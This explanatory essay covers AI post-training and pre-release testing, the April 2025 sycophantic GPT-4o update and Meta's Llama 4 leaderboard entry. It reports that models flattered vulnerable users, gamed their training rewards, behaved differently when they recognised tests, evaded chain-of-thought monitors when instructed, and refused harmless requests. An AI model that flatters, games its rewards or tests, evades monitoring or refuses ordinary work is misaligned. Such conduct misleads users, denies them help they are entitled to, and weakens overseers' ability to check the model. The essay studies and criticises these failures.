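# Constraints on AI engineers' design choices and on what they can say about them in public

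## How AI models are tuned and tested, and what restrains those who do it

The engineers who build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide which answers to reward in training, which requests the model should refuse, and how much testing is enough before release. These choices shape how the model answers. The engineers' aims conflict because the answer a user likes best may not be the honest one, and a model that refuses every suspicious request will also refuse some ordinary ones. Engineers settle these conflicts at companies with launch dates, usage targets and trade secrets, and their contracts limit what they may tell outsiders about the result.

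Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model is fluent but a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained, produces George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model that Lambert's group trained further, produces Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. Engineers call this further training post-training. Post-training and the checks that developers run on its result make up the alignment pipeline.

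### Post-training

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Engineers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to produce similar ones. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users, it says that humans or existing models write these example answers. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.)

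Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a score, called a reward signal, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often produce the score by checking the answer. For most other requests, engineers train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it learns to predict which answer a person would prefer.

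A developer usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. In the simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal, and each w is the weight engineers give it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy is weighted 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.66, but if the weights are 0.5 each, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.60. An engineer who changes the weights can therefore make the model less candid without meaning to.

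In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described how they trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including settings that a user of the finished model could not have guessed. In the last stage of training, they added together a reward for reasoning, a general reward and a reward for keeping to one language. For helpfulness, they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and had it score only the final summary. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and scored the model's reasoning as well. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and they used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without answering better.

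Reward hacking is one form of a wider problem, which is that developers train models on an indirect measure of what users want. Human raters in a controlled setting stand in for the users, and the reward model only approximates the raters. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the training score keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts away from the one they started with. A heavier penalty restrains the problem more but may lengthen the training, which then takes more computing.

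### The checks before release

An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safety. In its post of May 2025 OpenAI sorted its checks before a release into four kinds:

- Offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Hands-on expert testing, in which experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaves well. OpenAI's informal name for this is "vibe checks".
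- Safety evaluations, which for the most capable models include tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and staff compare ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI called only its safety evaluations blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, and these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. In the same post, the company promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good.

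OpenAI has since added barriers earlier in the process. Its *Safety overview* (2026), issued with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, mentions an alignment evaluation that such a model must pass before staff may use it internally. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to outside release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These are the company's descriptions of its own procedure, and the strictness of such a test depends on its threshold for failure. Outside evaluators might contest that threshold, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that no uniform set of rules governs them.

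Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. One difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is looking for, unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often any one of them would misbehave.

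The public learns about such results mainly through the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. In its summary of the Astra card, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company chooses what goes into the card, but it includes some unfavourable results.

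### Recurring tradeoffs

Tuning a chatbot for user approval discourages candour. Someone who shows it a weak business plan may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to an accurate list of faults. Lambert attributes part of the problem to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Early chatbots became notorious for this. In one example that Lambert reproduces, a user asked how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, and the model declined to help harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such failures partly to the guidelines the modelling team used to choose its data, so how a model balances the two is partly a human decision. A model can also improve at both tasks at once. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor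 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Safety testing can delay a model's release. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests and now allowed days. By November 2026, OpenAI had written that stricter requirements slowed its releases. That month, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, proposed that a legislature, rather than the developer, set a minimum wait before staff could use a new version for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might later rise to 90.

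Making a model's reasoning easier to read can reduce its performance. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. DeepSeek's model tended to mix languages in its chain of thought, so Guo and colleagues rewarded it for the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, and performance fell slightly. Readability matters for safety because people check the chain of thought for misbehaviour. How well they can detect misbehaviour this way is called monitorability. OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability had declined and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. The decline shows what a developer could lose by putting performance first, though OpenAI did not present it as a tradeoff it had chosen to make.

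A high test score may not represent a model's usual performance. A developer can raise a model's result on a well-known test by writing a special prompt that no ordinary user would type, and Lambert reports rumours that large laboratories do this. He also notes that scores from repeated runs under identical conditions typically have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, and that changing the prompt format can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero. Small leads in company announcements therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the company ran the test.

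### Why people do not speak

Pressure on these choices often comes from how a company measures its staff. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who assessed the social and ethical risks of AI systems at six companies. Interviewees said that companies rewarded product teams for launching, and that the people who assessed a risk might have no power to act on it. Only two of the 30 were engineers, so the study reflects the views of reviewers more than those of people who tune models. Confidentiality commitments also kept some interviewees from answering fully, even though the researchers removed identifying details from the transcripts.

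A contractual ban is one of four reasons someone who works on a model might not discuss a tradeoff in public. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, such as the weights on reward signals or the result of an unpublished test. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with facts that are already public. Researchers may also need the company's approval to publish their work, a process called publication review. In some places, statutes protect certain reports of danger or wrongdoing even if a contract forbids them.

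Other people are free to speak but would suffer for it professionally or financially. Most American employees work at will, which means the employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless a law or contract forbids the actual reason. Many also hold vested equity, which is shares or share-like units they have already earned. At a fast-growing company this equity can be worth more than years of salary, so a threat to take it away or block its sale can silence someone even when no court would. A reputation for disloyalty may also keep a person from getting their next job.

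Some people cannot disclose certain facts about a model because they do not know them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to game those tests. OpenAI says that its staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one update. An engineer may therefore know one adjustment well but have little idea what the combination does.

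Some people keep quiet because they think speaking would do harm. A tester who has found a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers by publishing it before the developer has a fix. Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test because, as Lambert explains, text on the public web often ends up in the training data of later models.

The four reasons look alike from outside but call for different remedies. Cancelling a non-disparagement clause, for example, doesn't help an engineer who never saw the test results. The reasons also overlap. A company may call a detail dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, and an employee with shares at stake may find a confidentiality clause convenient. Stated motives therefore need checking against contracts, dates and what each person could have known. Open admissions need the same checks, and they show what a company was able to say once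 it chose to. For each episode at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic between 2020 and late 2026, the question is which of the four reasons applied, if any, and which tradeoff it kept from the public.

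## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people. In one exchange that VentureBeat (2025) reproduced, a user asked in misspelt English for an estimate of their IQ, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145. A critic of the industry posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals in the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user's strength and courage.

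OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May the company published an account of what went wrong, detailed enough for outsiders to reconstruct the training change and the decision to launch.

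### The added reward

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI explained that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

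A shift in reward weights can make a flattering answer beat a candid one, and another invented example shows how two changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

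Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two totals are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.375.

| Weight on feedback (w) | Candid total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Suppose that w, feedback's share of the total reward, starts at 0.2 and that two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.1. Each team tests its own change alone and finds that the candid answer still scores higher. With both changes in place, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores slightly higher. Feedback's share can rise without anyone changing the primary reward. If engineers leave that reward at a weight of 1 and add a feedback signal with a weight of 0.6, feedback makes up 0.6/1.6 of the total, or 0.375. OpenAI's postmortem described this kind of interaction, but it gave no weights,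 and the company's real signals may not combine by simple addition.

### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who talk with each model at length said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

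OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

In a launch meeting, a measured gain has an advantage over an unmeasured doubt. An A/B test gives the size and direction of an effect, while a tester who feels that something is off can't say how many users it will affect or what evidence would settle the matter. A sycophancy evaluation could have quantified the doubt, but OpenAI didn't have one. Everyone in the meeting can also see the drawbacks of a delay, whereas its benefit depends on the doubt being right, which nobody may ever find out if the launch doesn't happen. It can also be reasonable to discount such doubts, because almost any change of tone will seem odd to people who know the old version well, and a company that stopped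 for every odd feeling would release very little.

However, that case depends on the A/B test being an independent check, and it was only partly independent. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the updated model on such ratings. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether the answers people rewarded were good for them. The expert testers were better placed to notice if they weren't, because they judged the model against the Model Spec and their own sense of how it should behave.

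In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, called sycophancy "the inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests. He saw the same thing in Microsoft's Copilot. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, since a developer can also measure flattery and penalise it, but he was right that the incentive to flatter users doesn't depend on one company's carelessness.

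OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give volunteers early access to some versions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. If the company does let testers' impressions block releases, it will sometimes block a good release.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On 25 April OpenAI told users very little about the update. It wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that the update improved how GPT-4o saved memories and solved scientific and technical problems, and that "subtle changes" made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It did not mention the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark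 results because the improvements were harder to quantify.

OpenAI had given a similar reason in a release note of August 2024. It said that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. The Decoder quotes the company describing model updates as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". This difficulty explains part of the silence, because staff may not have foreseen the combined effect of the changes. But they knew they had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and could have said so without new research.

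Named employees said more once users complained. Altman conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery). On 27 April he wrote that the last couple of updates had made it sycophantic and annoying. The next day Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with unintended effects and wrote that the team had "found an antidote". Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit. According to ISPR's *Perils of presence* (2025), she said that the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI said in its first official explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one of 2 May.

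In those few days, the explanation changed from a faulty system message, a small error that staff can correct overnight, to a reward that taught the model to flatter, a training flaw that changing the system prompt only partly hides. The shift needn't mean that anyone was concealing the cause, since McLaughlin was writing during the repair and OpenAI was still investigating. Trade secrecy did not prevent the company from describing, within about a week of the release, a reward signal, a disagreement before launch and a missing evaluation.

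The postmortem was unsigned, however, and OpenAI did not name the people who had approved the launch or those who had doubted it. In July, four former US government technologists asked in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) who had authorised the release, what threshold the model had to meet, and what the company had known about sycophancy beforehand. They also noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

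### What journalists and lawsuits added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

The reporters found that engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's postmortem had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it cited only "positive signals" from users to explain the launch. It left out the higher return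 rate. This omission is important because a higher return rate is a commercial result, as well as whatever evidence of quality users' preferences provide. Choosing the version users like best also selects for approval a second time, after the training reward has already done so.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI's hiring of an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 had been controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI pays attention to returning users because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful.

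The two accounts differ on the testers' warning. OpenAI had written that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH "off". According to the reporters, the team complained that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal test results. Still, a reader of the postmortem would conclude that the testers felt only vaguely uneasy, when, according to these employees, some of their colleagues had already identified the problem.

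The investigation also raised doubts about whether the reversal was complete. OpenAI had said that it was returning users to a version with "more balanced" answers. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Altman had called sycophantic. They write that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They cite no source for this motive, but OpenAI did advertise improvements in science and coding in its release note of 27 March. If they are right, OpenAI accepted some remaining sycophancy to preserve the model's technical ability, and did not mention this choice in its postmortem.

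The investigation also reports nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital, and three died. The article describes harms across the spring and summer, but HH was in general use for only a few days, so the cases don't measure the harm done by the April update. The timing of the crises also doesn't establish that the conversations caused them.

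Several families have asked courts to decide that point. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI replied in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and it separately acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Lawyers filed seven more suits in November. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese case index 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which summarises an Associated Press report. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it was reviewing the complaints. The index lists the suits as continuing. The alleged warnings concern GPT-4o's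 original release in May 2024 and are separate from the testers' doubts of April 2025.

Lawsuits can force companies to produce internal messages, but the messages may concern other matters. In spring 2026 Elon Musk's case against OpenAI brought emails, diary entries and text messages into court. The case was about whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit origins, and the judge made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

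### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Soon after the rollback, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI did change its training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's main fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

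This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure. But the card does not give a score that would have blocked the launch, or specify whether OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the result has a weakness similar to that of the April A/B test.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made progress on this. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also created a new set of tests for emotional reliance.

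OpenAI's record on announcements is mixed. It now publishes notes on small changes in tone, and in June 2025 it listed known limitations for a voice update, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. But its notes on five updates to ChatGPT's style between January and May 2026 describe improvements and list no known limitations in behaviour. One of these notes, from March, reveals a flaw in the previous version, which had ended answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

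OpenAI was more open about a tradeoff in a release note of February 2026. On 10 January it had reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on two settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It had also reduced the time on a third setting by mistake, and it reversed that change on 4 February. The company wrote that it was looking for the best balance between quality and speed. Users learned of the changes from the release notes more than three weeks after 10 January.

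None of these notes mentions a launch that OpenAI held back because of sycophancy, but a company has little reason to announce a release that never happened. In June 2025, OpenAI did withdraw a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week of release, after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. Such monitoring works after release, whereas OpenAI promised in May 2025 to act before a model's release.

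### Shortened safety testing

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that safety testing at OpenAI had become shorter and less thorough. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, contrasts the six months of testing for GPT-4 with the days available for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was then preparing to release. Sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

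Two of the criticisms concerned the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could misuse its models, for example to develop a biological weapon. A thorough test includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on specialised data, to find out how capable a determined user could make it. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public receives a version the testers never saw.

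OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. These replies answer some of the objections. Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, so fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing. But automation doesn't help with a risk that nobody has written a test for, and outsiders can't judge how similar a checkpoint is to the final model without access to both.

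When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept the promise. An employee with so little information could not have told the public much, even if their contract had allowed it.

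The Georgetown brief lists the shortened testing among the events leading up to the GPT-4o update. The sequence suggests a link, but it doesn't show that a lack of time caused the April failure. The people who spoke to the Financial Times described tests for severe misuse, and OpenAI's postmortem describes a warning that the company received in time and overruled. More testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to measure flattery.

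### Engagement and advertising

The return rate that had favoured HH remained a goal after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff in October 2025. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The people tuning ChatGPT were therefore working towards a growth target while they tried to make it less likely to encourage dependence, though this does not show that anyone made the model more flattering to reach the target.

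In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's move towards advertising in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a guest essay for the New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." According to Scripps News, she argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship troubles and career worries, creating an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She argued that a business selling advertising based on this material would have a reason to influence users in ways that "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

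Her argument extends the logic of the April update to advertising. Subscriptions already reward a company for bringing people back, and advertising also rewards it for keeping them talking, since longer use creates more chances to show ads. She wrote that an erosion of OpenAI's principles for the sake of engagement "may already be underway", and that optimising for engagement can make people feel more dependent on AI for support. She presented the first claim as a suspicion. The second has some support from a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the participants with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. This correlation doesn't show whether heavy use harmed them or whether people who were already struggling used it more.

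Scripps News describes OpenAI's stated position on advertising only as an interest in "sustainable revenue models" as competition intensified. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News's request for comment on Hitzig's essay.

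## Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry of April 2025

In the month of the GPT-4o update, Meta also tuned a model to win the approval of people who rate chatbots. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and mentioned a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. That score came from "an experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. The post gave no LMArena score for the downloadable version.

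### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, and many people call it Arena. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two models picked by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations don't influence it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

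A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the recorded votes. On the scale that LMArena uses, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. If two models have ratings a and b, the probability that a visitor prefers the first is:

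P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Where many models have similar ratings, a model can climb several places by winning only a slightly larger share of votes.

The formula doesn't account for why people voted as they did. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagined one model that gives correct but terse answers and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted ones. To separate style from substance, they added each answer's length, headings, bold type and lists to the calculation. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, which LMArena calls style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

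LMArena later studied tone as well, and reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same odds as a 100-point lead. But enthusiastic answers may also be longer or better. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* uses a regression to estimate each feature's effect separately, and found coefficients of 0.238 for answer length, 0.029 for a very positive tone and about zero for the number of emojis. A chatty model thus seems to gain votes mainly by writing more, and somewhat by being cheerful. These are correlations, and some long answers win because they are more complete. Still, visitors notice length and warmth at once, whereas checking a fact takes work that the site doesn't require.

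### The entry and the released model

Meta's entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. It came fifth with style control, according to The Decoder (2025). People who had downloaded Maverick were puzzled because their copy didn't seem that good. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, with the questions, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

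In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to revise its policy and added the released version of Maverick to the site. The Decoder reported that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that the gaps between scores were small. AI News reported that it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

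Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. Meta's spokesperson said that the company often tried different variants. Lambert, who wrote the textbook on post-training, was harsher in Interconnects' *Llama 4*. He called the results "fake" and thought Meta's failure to release the model behind them was a major slight to its community. His complaint holds even if the entry was within the rules, because Meta's sentence combined the cost of one model with the score of another, and a reader could easily take "experimental" to mean an early copy of Maverick.

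The separate version also hid a tradeoff. In the same launch post, Meta wrote that its biggest challenge in post-training Maverick had been balancing image and text input, reasoning, and conversational ability, and it claimed to have balanced them well. But the LMArena score measured the conversational ability of a version tuned for conversation. Meta published no reasoning or coding results for that version, so readers could not tell how much the tuning had weakened its other abilities.

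A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website, whose author claimed to have resigned from Meta. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* printed a translation, which said the company's leaders had suggested mixing the test sets of various benchmarks into post-training to produce a result that "looks okay". (A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and training on its questions is like giving a pupil the exam in advance.) Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that the author also claimed to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. The post remains unverified. AI News' *Meta Denies Llama 4 AI Benchmark Cheating Allegations* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, replied that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". His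 denial concerned training on test sets, not entering an unreleased version on LMArena.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's rules had given a few large developers an advantage. They examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also gathered about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves, in order to find unreleased ones. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on LMArena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they discarded.

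A developer can raise its score this way even if its versions are all equally good. Suppose that it enters ten of them, and that each score has a random error because only a limited number of people vote. The errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one score then has a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points too high. The chance that all ten are is 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 50%. So about half the time the best score is more than 15 points too high. On average, the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations, which makes the published score 15.4 points too high. The excess grows slowly with more versions:

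| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of the error is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, so it falls to 10 points at about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points at 3,000. An excess of 15 points means only about two extra wins per hundred votes, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

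Singh and colleagues tried this on LMArena itself by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can pick the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this noise.

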